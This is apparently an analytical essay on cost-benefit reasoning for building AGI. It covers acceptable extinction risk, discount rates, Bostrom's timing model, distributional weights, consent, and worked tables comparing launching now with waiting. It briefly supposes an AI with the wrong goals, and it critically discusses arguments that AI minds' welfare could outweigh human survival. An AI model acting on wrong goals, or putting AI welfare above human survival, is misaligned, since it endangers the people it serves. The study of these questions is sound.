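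Nobody has good data on how effective the spending would be, so the paper supports the claim that the stakes could justify enormous spending better than it supports any particular budget. Outsiders can still use it to ask a developer that publishes a probability of catastrophe how much of that risk its safety budget removes, and why doubling the budget would not be worth it.

### Measured benefits and projected ones

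AI's measured effect on the whole economy is still small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found rapidly growing use and a boom in data centres, but concluded that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly has earlier causes. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that financial markets react strongly to news about AI, while figures for output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived.

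Some benefits may not appear in the statistics. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, point out that the American national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Their indirect estimates suggest that AI raises productivity, though the result is less robust when they change their assumptions about timing. Carollo and colleagues think most of the transition is still to come.

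*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios in which AI makes the American economy 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be. In the last, growth reaches 15% a year. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and leaves out catastrophic risks. Its second author, Charles Jones, also did the best-known calculation of the acceptable risk, but Anthropic hasn't combined that calculation with the paper's model of the gains.

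Forecasters expect less growth than in the extreme scenario. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in each group was growth of 2.5% a year. The economists expected only about 3.5% even if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how soon it would arrive. AI's recent results in mathematics are mainly evidence about how soon it will arrive, so they leave most of this disagreement unresolved.

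Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that AI's abilities are growing very fast but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Among other things, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things it makes cheap. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, while Dario Amodei has said 10% to 15%.

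The evidence on health is thinner, which matters because so much of the argument for taking risks depends on longer lives. Narrow systems have produced measured gains. In a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that screening with AI support detected 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. But earlier detection doesn't necessarily prevent deaths, and the system was nothing like AGI. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years, but no trial or mortality record yet shows how likely that is.

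### Discounting from first principles

Most of the gains would arrive over decades, so a developer also has to choose a discount rate. The usual starting point is a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. Suppose someone gives up a dollar today and receives *e*^(*rt*) dollars in *t* years. The exchange leaves them no better or worse off if

*u*′(*c*₀) = *e*^(−δ*t*) × *u*′(*c*ₜ) × *e*^(*rt*),

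where *u*′(*c*) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes *c*. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, and the value of an extra dollar falls as *c*^(−η), this simplifies to

*r* = δ + η*g*.

Here *r* is the discount rate for money and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. η is the same curvature as before. It enters because people in a growing economy will be richer later and will get less from an extra dollar. δ is the rate at which wellbeing itself counts for less simply because it comes later. (Some economists include in δ the chance that nobody will be alive.)

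If δ is 1% and η is 1, the discount rate is 2% when growth is 1% and 3% when growth is 2%. If δ stays at 1% but η is 2 and growth is 3%, the rate is 7%. The table discounts one benefit and one loss, both a century away, at 2% and at the official US rates of 3% and 7%.

| Discount rate | Value today of a $10 trillion benefit | Value today of a $1,000 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.4 trillion | $138 trillion |
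| 3% | $520 billion | $52 trillion |
| 7% | $12 billion | $1.2 trillion |

The discount rate shrinks both columns in the same proportion, so it changes the decision only when gains and losses come at different times. If the $10 trillion arrived today and the loss came a century later, the break-even probability of the loss would be 7% at the lowest discount rate and 19% at the middle one. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit would outweigh even a certain loss.

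It is easy to confuse a discount rate for money with one for wellbeing. The official 3% is a rate for money and already allows for people getting richer, while Growiec and Prettner's 3% applies to wellbeing itself. Their rate counts a person's happiness a century from now at about a twentieth of the same happiness today. At that rate, with η at 1.5 and 30% growth, their planner would accept certain human extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. If δ, the wellbeing rate, were 0.2% instead, the minimum would be 3,567 years.

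Very fast growth makes the choice of discount rate even more important. With δ at 1% and η at 2, the rate is 5% when the economy grows at 2%, 21% when it grows at 10% and 61% when it grows at 30%. An extra $1,000 in 20 years is worth $368 today at the 5% rate, $15 at 21% and about half a cent at 61%. A developer that forecasts very fast growth therefore has to discount each future dollar much more heavily.

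Discounting doesn't shrink the value of future lives in the same way. In the 10% case, a year of life valued at $250,000 today would still have a present value of about $234,000 if it came 20 years from now. Discounting the $250,000 at 21% would leave only about $3,700, but this ignores that people would be more than seven times richer by then and, with η at 2, would value a year of life at more than 60 times as many dollars. For a change as large as AGI, adding up utility in the worlds with and without it, as Jones does, is safer than applying one discount rate to both.

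### When the worst cases dominate

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman identified a more basic difficulty. He proved that the expected loss from a poorly understood danger can have no upper limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem". This happens when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they get worse (a "fat tail") and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

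Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster halves everyone's consumption, a 0.5% chance that it leaves them with a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it leaves an eighth, and so on forever. With η at 2, the loss of utility roughly doubles at each step while the probability halves, so every step adds about the same amount to the expected loss. The sum grows without limit, even though the total chance of any disaster is only 2%. If the probability instead fell by three quarters at each step, the sum would be finite. Nobody could tell from decades of data which of the two tails was correct, because almost all the difference between them lies in events that haven't happened.

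The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in special circumstances. It assumes that society would pay almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of near-zero consumption, and people don't behave that way about asteroids or other remote dangers. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including a failure to act as the evidence came in.

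Nordhaus's first point applies well to AGI. If death counts as zero, extinction is a very large but finite loss, so the dismal theorem doesn't follow. Weitzman recognised that some cap on the loss, similar to a value of statistical life for the whole of civilisation, would make the answer finite but heavily dependent on the cap. Nordhaus's second point is weaker for AGI, because people might get no chance to correct course after a sudden loss of control.

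Infinite values can also favour building AGI. When η is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and Jones finds that infinite consumption then justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result he considers unappealing. When both options have infinite value, they can't be compared, and Growiec and Prettner mark such cases "not defined". A world without AGI also has fat-tailed dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so an infinite expected loss from building AGI isn't enough to settle the case against it. These infinities all come from how the formula behaves at levels of wealth or misery that nobody has experienced.

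### The inputs to publish

A developer can't avoid these choices, but it can show how much each one affects the result. The table starts from Jones's single gamble with η at 2, 10% growth and no health gains, which gives an acceptable risk of 4.9%. It then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value and acceptable risk | High value and acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature, η | 1.01: 35% | 3: 1.9% |
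| Value of a year of life, in years' consumption | 3: 8.7% | 12: 2.6% |
| Growth with AGI | 4%: 2.5% | 30%: 6.3% |
| Yearly discount on future wellbeing, net of births | 0%: 3.5% | 3%: 5.7% |
| Cut in the death rate | None: 4.9% | Half: 29% |

Whether AGI would bring 4% growth or 30% matters less here than the curvature, η, or the effect on lifespans. If η is 2 or more, a developer that wants to justify a risk above a few per cent would need to concentrate on evidence about ageing and disease.

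The developer should publish a value and a range for every row, along with the growth and death rates it expects without AGI. It should also say whether it treats everyone dying together as worse than the same number of separate deaths, and what limits it puts on the best and worst outcomes. For each benefit, it should say whether someone has measured it or only projected it.

Publishing the inputs would help explain disagreements. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known forecasts that use the same formula but reach very different conclusions, purely because their inputs differ. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* already lets visitors change the assumptions behind its economic scenarios, and it lists criticisms from outside economists that the company hasn't yet resolved. The page could also let visitors enter a probability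 of extinction.

The developer should release its code as well. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, which uses Jones's model to calculate how long a pause in AI development should last, contained a programming error that affected its table of the best pause lengths. The correction came with new code in August 2025. Growiec and Prettner's paper gives its main acceptable risk as 0.28% in one place and 0.0028% in another, but readers can tell from its table that 0.28% is correct.

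## Deciding whose gains and losses count

Jones treats society as many copies of one average person. Real people would gain very different amounts from AGI, and some can't wait long for it. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. A developer can greatly change its break-even probability just by choosing which of these people to count.

The highest figures come from a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on particular people, usually those already alive. An impersonal view also counts the good lives that future people could have had.

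### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view and first compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. He assumes that without it the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

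(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so the break-even probability is about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years and on the discount rate. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even probability would be 33%. With the full 1,400 years but a discount rate of 3% a year, it would be 44%, because the 40 years would be worth about 18 years today and the 1,400 years only about 33. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests that they value the later years of a very long life less than the earlier ones.

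Like Jones, Bostrom recognises that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart disease, where the patient might benefit from waiting for a better surgeon but could die in the meantime. Suppose building today carries a 50% risk of extinction, and each year of research removes 5% of the remaining risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best plan is to wait about nine years and then accept a 32% risk. That gives people a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 if they build at once. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to 4%, but life expectancy would be only 414 years, because 71% of the people now alive would die before superintelligence was built.

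The table applies Bostrom's formulas to this example, adding one assumption at a time.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Best wait | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9 years | 32% |
| Later years count for 3% less each year | 15 years | 23% |
| Life with superintelligence is twice as good | 6 years | 37% |
| Extra years matter less to people who have many | 9 years | 31% |

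These waits are probably too short, because the model overestimates how many people would die during them. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, or 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The true rate will rise as the people now alive get older, but even at 1% a year, the wait in the first row would be 23 years and the accepted risk would be 15%.

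Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse-off favours building AGI sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. One might object that people who have reached 70 have already had a full life, so priority should go to the young, which would favour waiting longer. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, when a study asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would part with no more than a month.

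In more elaborate versions of the model, safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. These versions often recommend reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, with a longer pause if it keeps failing safety tests. This advice assumes that developers can safely keep and study a system they don't yet trust, because the model places all the danger at launch.

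Bostrom cautions that nobody can simply choose the date, and that a badly run pause could move the work into secret or military programmes or become a permanent ban. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Replying to critics online, he said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. He also said that the 97% figure is only about when life expectancy rises and doesn't mean that such a risk is acceptable.

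### The assumption of very long lives

The model assumes that a superintelligence which doesn't kill everyone will almost stop ageing. Doubt about this lowers the break-even probability less than one might expect. If there were only a 10% chance of the 1,400 years, and otherwise no gain, the average would still be 176 years and the break-even probability 77%. A tiny chance of an enormous lifespan can dominate this calculation, just as a tiny chance of extinction dominates others. A developer that uses such a figure should therefore also show the result with a gain of 10 or 20 years.

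Other routes to longer lives would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom agrees that if doctors found an effective treatment for ageing without AGI, people could reasonably wait much longer for a safe system. In his example, a therapy that would soon slow age-related decline by 90% might justify waiting 50 years to launch AGI. A developer that uses the prospect of longer lives to justify a large risk should therefore compare AGI with spending the same money on ageing research and narrow medical AI.

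Critics also pointed out that the model treats death as the worst outcome. A powerful group might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and the same medicine that would extend lives in a good future would prolong their suffering. If there is a 20% chance of 1,400 years as bad as the good ones would be good, the break-even probability of extinction falls from 97% to 57%. The 20% is invented, but a developer that counts centuries of extra happiness also has to consider the possibility of such a bad future.

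### Future generations

Bostrom is best known for the opposite emphasis. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued from the impersonal view that advanced technology could support an immense number of happy lives across the reachable universe. Delay would therefore cause an extremely large loss, but a catastrophe that prevented this future altogether would cause a far larger one, so he concluded that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed.

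If civilisation would last a billion years at a constant size, delaying AGI by a year would lose a billionth of civilisation's value, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth. That reduction would be worth a delay of up to ten million years. On these assumptions, a developer would need a very strong reason to run a risk that waiting could reduce.

The choice between the two views thus matters more than almost any detail of either model. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was alarmed that Bostrom had worked out the person-affecting case and left the impersonal one for later. He thought policymakers might take the conclusion literally, while Bostrom could always disown it by saying he was only exploring a perspective. Bostrom replied that philosophers routinely work out what different positions imply, and that several of his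 earlier papers had done this for the impersonal view. That is a fair defence of the research, but a company using the 97% figure to justify its work would have to defend the view behind it.

One implication of that view is especially hard to accept. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of extinction in his model can also stand for the share of people who die. A 97% chance of killing everyone therefore counts the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the second option would produce terrible inequality. Both points may be right, but his model doesn't account for them.

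Someone can also care about future generations without being an impersonal utilitarian. Parents want their children to have children, and many people would be sorry to think that humanity was about to end. Bostrom allows for concern about other people, but only those now alive. He suggests that old people's concern for their grandchildren, which favours waiting, is roughly cancelled out by young people's concern for their grandparents. This leaves out any wish for humanity to continue after everyone now living has died.

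People disagree about how strongly the living want humanity to survive. Falling birth rates and governments' large debts suggest that people don't put their descendants first. But governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and people who care less about future generations may still want them to exist. Suppose each person valued humanity's survival as much as their own remaining life, and humanity would survive without AGI. With later years discounted at 3%, the break-even probability would fall from 44% to 28%. Without discounting, it would fall only from 97% to 94%, because the 1,400 years would outweigh nearly everything else.

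### AI minds as beneficiaries

Counting future beings usually favours caution, but it can weigh against caution if some of them are AIs. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could get far more benefit than humans from each unit of resources, partly because there could be so many of them. If their happiness counts equally, a future in which AIs replace humanity might be better than one in which humans survive.

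Suppose human lives are worth a total of 1 unit without AGI. If AGI goes well, human lives are worth 2 units and AI lives are worth 10. If it goes badly, humans die out and AI lives are still worth 10. If only humans count, the break-even probability of extinction is 50%. If humans and AIs count equally, building AGI is better even if human extinction is certain, because 10 is more than 1.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns about this reasoning in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He says many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, which tries to maximise the sum of wellbeing and gives no preference to any species. If the public voted to keep AI under human control, these people might see the vote as an obstacle to an enormous amount of AI happiness and accept some risk of human extinction to get around it, even if they didn't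 want humans to die out.

Hendrycks's evidence that they hold such views is weaker than his argument. He cites an estimate by one researcher, Andrew Critch of Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. He also lists marriages, shared houses and other ties between company staff and the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can. These ties don't show how a company weighs AI happiness against human lives.

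Hendrycks's alternative is a theory set out in Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*. An agent adds up the wellbeing of everyone affected, multiplying each one's wellbeing *w* by a measure *c* of how closely that being is connected to the agent:

value = Σ *c* × *w*.

This lets a parent put a child before a stranger and lets humans put humanity before AIs. The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* explains that connection here means similarity of information, so you should care more about people who resemble you more. Commenters in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* objected that this rule might excuse racism, which Hendrycks denies. One commenter pointed to a table in his paper that seems to give the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. The theory would also be awkward to use in a public case for AGI,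 because a Californian engineer and a Kenyan farmer would apply different weights and get different totals from the same facts.

The same thread contains better reasons for utilitarians to be cautious. AIs might feel nothing, or might suffer, and an AI with the wrong goals would have no particular reason to create happy minds. Another reply accused Hendrycks of rejecting impartiality merely because he dislikes its conclusions, when impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves. This is a serious objection to giving AIs no moral weight, but a weaker one to leaving hypothetical AIs' welfare out of the benefits. We can refuse to mistreat any conscious AIs that exist without treating the chance to create trillions more as a reason to endanger people.

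Hendrycks wants the US government to eventually block utilitarian influence inside AI companies. Policing employees' moral beliefs would be intrusive and hard to do fairly. A simpler rule would require each developer to publish its cost-benefit result without counting AI minds, and to show separately any benefit it claims for them.

### Winners and losers among the living

Even when only living humans count, some may lose from AGI while others gain. Economists often handle this with the Kaldor–Hicks compensation test. A policy passes if the winners could cover the losers' losses and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay.

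Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, with $60 billion going to wages and $40 billion to profits. AGI raises output to $130 billion, but wages fall to $45 billion while profits rise to $85 billion. The owners could pay the workers the $15 billion they lost and still be $30 billion better off, so AGI passes the cost-benefit test whether or not they pay. If they don't, the workers are 25% poorer.

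The usual defence of the test is that a government makes many decisions, so someone who loses from one will probably gain from another. That is reasonable for a new bypass, but much less convincing for a single change that could make people's skills worthless for the rest of their lives, especially if it also takes away the bargaining power they would need to demand a share of the gains.

The test makes no sense for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The winners could pay people in advance for accepting the risk, but the payment needed rises very fast as the risk grows. With the utility function from Jones's model and η at 2, someone with average American consumption would need about 6% more consumption for life to accept a 1% risk of death. To accept a 10% risk, they would need three times their current consumption. No amount of money would be enough for a risk above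 one in seven.

Distributional weights deal with inequality more directly. They multiply a gain to a poorer person by more than an equal gain to a richer one. A common formula for the weight is (average consumption ÷ the person's consumption)^η.

Suppose average consumption in a country is $40,000 a year, and AGI costs a person who consumes $20,000 a year $4,000 while giving a person who consumes $80,000 a year $12,000. Without weights, the net gain is $8,000. With η at 1, each person's weight is average consumption divided by their own, which gives 2 for the poorer person and 0.5 for the richer one. The loss then counts as $8,000 and the gain as $6,000, for a net loss of $2,000. If the richer person actually pays the poorer one $5,000, both are better off and the total is positive whatever the weights. A developer that promises widely shared gains should therefore say who will make the payments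 and what would oblige them to.

People who own shares in AI companies receive much of the profit. Being able to buy shares in listed companies mostly helps people who already have savings. Other people would have to gain through better wages, cheaper goods, medical advances or public spending, and each of these could fail to reach them.

Age also affects how much risk a person could accept. Suppose AGI would add 20 healthy years to everyone's life. Someone with eight years left could accept a 71% risk of immediate death without lowering their life expectancy, while someone with 60 years left could accept only 25%. The next table combines these differences in lifespan with differences in consumption, again with η at 2. The groups are invented, and those that gain or lose consumption start at the American average.

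| Group | Consumption if AGI goes well | Years left without and with AGI | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Triples | 40 and 40 | 10% |
| Workers who keep their jobs | Rises 20% | 40 and 40 | 2.7% |
| Workers who lose their jobs and get no compensation | Falls 30% | 40 and 40 | None |
| Old people who receive new treatments | Unchanged | 8 and 28 | 71% |
| Farmers whom neither the money nor the medicine reaches | Unchanged | 40 and 40 | None |

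If the groups are equal in size, adding up everyone's expected wellbeing gives a break-even extinction risk of about 12%. A project with an 8% risk would therefore pass, although three of the five groups would be better off without it.

The farmers may also live in a country with no say in the decision. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. Suppose that, on a common scale, AGI would bring a gain of 10 to each American and 1 to everyone else, while extinction would be a loss of 100 for each person. The break-even probability of extinction is then 9.1% if the analysis counts only Americans and 1.3% if it counts everyone. Americans could therefore decide to run a risk that is worthwhile for them but up to about seven times higher than the world's break-even level.

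Poor countries might still want AGI sooner. Bostrom notes that their people are younger on average than people in rich countries but can expect fewer remaining years of life. They would also gain the most from each extra dollar. This argument depends on the treatments and money from AGI reaching them, and Bostrom leaves aside which countries would benefit most.

### Consent

A heart patient who chooses an operation takes the risk alone, whereas a developer building superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including healthy people and people who had refused it. In *Gambling with our lives*, Huamani (2026) reported the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who objected to a risk that the company's staff and investors share with billions of people who never agreed to it.

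Whether a risk is chosen or imposed also affects the numbers. The $10 million value of a life is based partly on the pay of workers in dangerous jobs, who can turn the work down and are compensated if they take it. Most people exposed to the risk from AGI can't refuse it or collect payment for it, so the pay a worker accepts for a small risk doesn't show that a company may impose the same risk without compensating people.

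Häggström thinks an ordinary person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would sooner answer with an obscenity than name even 1%. He acknowledges that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all.

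A majority vote would not fully solve the problem. Children can't vote, and a majority could impose a deadly risk on the minority. It could also vote for a long delay and deny dying people a treatment they would have accepted the risk to get. Imposing the delay seems easier to justify than imposing the risk, because a delay leaves dying people with the prospects they already had, while a catastrophe takes decades of life from people. A strict utilitarian would reject that distinction and count only the years lost. Still, a majority's agreement would give a developer much more authority than its executives' approval does.

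The people who now weigh these risks are also unusual. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to studying existential risk rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist values that most people don't share. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. A developer with these values could take too much risk or too little, depending on how it combined them.

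Pollsters could find out whether the public would accept a particular gamble, but only by asking about that gamble. Someone who says AI is moving too fast might still accept a one-in-10,000 risk in exchange for a cure for cancer, and someone who likes using AI might refuse a 1% risk whatever the benefit. The November survey of AI researchers' views on slowing development can't settle this either, because researchers can't consent for everyone else.

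A useful survey would describe the likely gains, the risk of extinction and the option of waiting, then vary the numbers to find where people change their minds. It would cover many countries and test different wordings, since people may answer differently if the question compares AGI to surgery or to Russian roulette. It should also ask what respondents believe about the technology because, as Bostrom points out, groups may want different dates for AGI because they disagree about the danger or about how good life would be afterwards, and better information could change their answers. A survey wouldn't amount to consent, but it could show that most people reject the trade a developer proposes to make for them.

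### A table of gains and risks by group

A developer could publish much of this in one table. The rows would divide people by country, income, age and health, occupation, and whether they own shares in AI companies. Children need their own row because others decide for them. People not yet born and possible AI minds should appear below the main total, so readers can include or exclude them.

For each group, the developer should give the number of people and a range for the change in their income, remaining years of healthy life, and risk of death, compared with the stated alternative. The table should also show how the gains would reach them, for example whether the developer is counting on a general promise of cheaper medicine or a signed agreement to supply a drug at cost. Where a group is likely to lose, the developer should count only compensation that someone has already committed to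 pay, and state the amount.

The table should also record whether anyone representing each group took part in the decision. The developer should give the break-even probability for each group and for the total, with and without distributional weights. Readers could then see whether the total passed only because of very large gains to shareholders, or because of centuries of extra life that most of the people in the table might never receive.

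## A worked case with numbers

The central calculation behind such a table is short enough to do by hand. This version uses only illustrative inputs to estimate how many more years an average person alive today can expect if developers build AGI now, all wait ten years before building it, or never build it.

| Illustrative input | Value |
|---|---|
| Years left without AGI | 40 |
| Chance that building now kills everyone | 10% |
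| The same chance after a ten-year wait | 4% |
| People who die of other causes during the wait | 8%, after five years on average |
| Years left after launch if AGI goes well | 80 in one case, 1,400 in the other |

The 10% is within the range that surveys and insiders have given, and the 4% is a guess at what ten years of safety research might achieve. The 40 and 1,400 years come from Bostrom, as does the figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which adds up to just under 8% of eight billion people over ten years. That 8% is too high because it includes some children not yet born, but it also leaves out the rise in the death rate as the people now alive get older.

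### Build now, wait or never build

If success gives people 80 more years, building now offers everyone a 90% chance of them:

0.90 × 80 = 72 years.

If developers wait, 8% of people get only five more years. The other 92% live through the ten years and then face a 4% risk:

0.08 × 5 + 0.92 × (10 + 0.96 × 80) = 80.3 years.

If success is worth 80 years, waiting is better by about eight years. If success is worth 1,400 years, building now gives 1,260 years and waiting gives 1,246, so building now is better by 14. The two options are equal when success is worth about 571 years.

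If lives are very long, nearly all the value comes after launch, so the better plan gives people the higher chance of reaching that period. That chance is 90% if developers build now and 88.3% (0.92 × 0.96) if they wait. If only 80 years are at stake, the ten years that people live during the wait outweigh this difference of 1.7 percentage points.

Counting deaths instead of life-years would hide that distinction. The blog post *Guys I might be an e/acc* (the term means a supporter of faster AI development) starts a similar calculation from 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year pause and a 10% risk without the pause. On the inputs in the table, building now leads to 800 million expected deaths. Waiting leads to 934 million, of which 640 million are from ordinary causes and 294 million from AGI. A count of deaths therefore favors building now even if success adds only 40 years, because it ignores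 how long people live before they die.

The 80-year result is weaker than it looks because it assumes that people who wait still get a full 80 years after launch, so the wait itself lengthens their lives. Under this assumption, waiting would come out ahead even if building now carried no risk. The assumption makes sense only if medicine can restore everyone to the same state of health whatever their age. If the 80 years run from today instead, people who wait have 70 left at launch, and waiting gives 71.4 years against 72 for building now.

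Both plans are much better than never building, which gives 40 years. The break-even risk *x* for building now solves (1 − *x*) × 80 = 40, so *x* is 50%. With 1,400 years instead of 80, the break-even risk is 97%, which is Bostrom's figure.

Comparing only two launch dates is not enough to find the best plan. If the risk falls by the same proportion each year, from 10% today to 4% after ten years, it will be 7.6% after three. With deaths spread evenly, waiting three years gives 1,266 years in the 1,400-year case, more than either building now or waiting ten. A developer could therefore correctly show that building now is better than a ten-year delay and still have chosen the wrong date.

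### Discounting and future people

At a discount rate of 3% a year, applied continuously, *T* years of life starting today are worth

(1 − e^(−0.03*T*)) / 0.03.

This reduces 40 years to 23.3 and 1,400 years to 33.3, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 1 − 23.3/33.3, or 30%. Bostrom's model gave 44% at the same discount rate because its constant death rate makes the 40 years worth only about 18.

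Building now is worth 0.90 × 33.3, or 30.0 discounted years. For waiting, five years are worth 4.64 and ten are worth 8.64, and everything after launch shrinks by a further factor of 0.741:

0.08 × 4.64 + 0.92 × (8.64 + 0.741 × 0.96 × 33.3) = 30.1.

The two plans are now nearly equal, so a small change can determine which is better. Building now would be preferable if life after AGI were just 2% better than life today.

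The figures so far cover only people now alive. Suppose humanity's survival is worth another *F* life-years for each of them. Building now adds 0.90*F* and waiting adds 0.96*F*, so in the undiscounted 1,400-year case waiting is better when 0.06*F* exceeds the 14-year advantage of building now, which requires *F* to be above about 232. That is equivalent to 232 more years of a world with eight billion people. Anyone who gives future generations substantial weight will therefore prefer to wait.

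| Case | Never build | Build now | Wait ten years | Break-even risk, building now against never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 40 | 72 | 80.3 | 50% |
| 1,400 years | 40 | 1,260 | 1,246 | 97% |
| 80 years, discounted at 3% | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 23% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 23.3 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 30% |
| 1,400 years, with humanity's survival worth another 1,000 | 1,040 | 2,160 | 2,206 | 57% |

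The last row assumes that humanity would survive without AGI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that superintelligence could protect people from other existential threats, such as engineered pathogens, so a delay leaves them exposed for longer. If those threats carried a 1% chance of extinction during the ten years, and a successful AGI would remove them, *F* would have to be above about 520 for waiting to be the better choice. If the chance were more than 6.25%, waiting would make humanity less likely to survive.

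### One developer's choice

A single developer can't make the whole industry wait, so it can only compare the world with and without itself. In the 1,400-year case, if its presence cuts the total risk by one percentage point, it adds 0.01 × 1,400, or 14 life-years per living person. If it raises the risk by one point, it takes away the same amount. A developer that can't tell whether it raises or lowers the risk can't claim that the world is better off with it. Separate figures for each developer also don't add up to the effect of the industry, as with the five developers who each added one point.

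The benefit of an earlier launch can also be measured in life-years. In the 1,400-year case, delaying launch by a year loses about nine life-years per person if the risk stays at 10%. A developer that brings AGI forward by a year could count those nine years as a benefit, but cutting the risk by 0.65 percentage points would gain just as many. If safety researchers would have used the year to cut the risk by a full point, the developer has done net harm.

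Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. A four-month pause would mean a loss of about three life-years per person, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The pause is less worthwhile if a careless rival uses those months to launch first.

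### The inputs that reverse the answer

The next table changes one input at a time from the undiscounted 1,400-year case, in which building now beats the ten-year wait by 14 years. The inputs that could most easily reverse this result come first, based on both how far each would have to move and how uncertain it is.

| Input | Illustrative value | Waiting wins if it is | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
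| Risk of building now | 10% | Above 11% | Informed estimates vary enormously |
| Risk after waiting | 4% | Below 2.9% | A guess |
| Yearly discount rate | 0% | Above 2.4% | A value judgement |
| Worth of humanity's survival, in life-years per living person | 0 | Above 232 | A value judgement |
| Years left if AGI goes well | 1,400 | Below 571 | A projection |
| People who die during the wait | 8% | Below 7% | Death records |
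| Years left without AGI | 40 | No value reverses it | Population statistics |

The figure for deaths during the wait ranks low in the table because it is fairly well known, although a small change in it would be enough to alter the result. It still needs care, because using Bostrom's constant death rate would raise it to about 22% and reduce the value of waiting from 1,246 years to 1,057.

The result depends most on the two risks, which probably rise and fall together. Suppose ten years of research always removes 60% of the risk. If the risk today is 1%, building now gives 1,386 years and waiting gives 1,292. If it is 30%, building now gives 980 and waiting gives 1,143. The two plans give equal years at a risk of about 11.6%, well within the range that informed people defend. Because the plans are nearly equal at 10%, a developer that published only that row would make the answer look more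 settled than it is.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some of the missing factors favour building now and others favour waiting. The table adds them one at a time, using invented probabilities for what happens at launch.

| Added to the 1,400-year case | Build now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,260 | 1,246 |
| A disaster that kills a tenth of people: 5% chance now, 2% later | 1,253 | 1,244 |
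| Permanent misrule that makes life worthless: 5% chance now, 2% later | 1,190 | 1,220 |
| The same misrule: 5% chance now, 10% later | 1,190 | 1,117 |
| People stop half of all fatal launches in time, now or later | 1,330 | 1,272 |
| People can stop half of them only after the wait | 1,260 | 1,272 |

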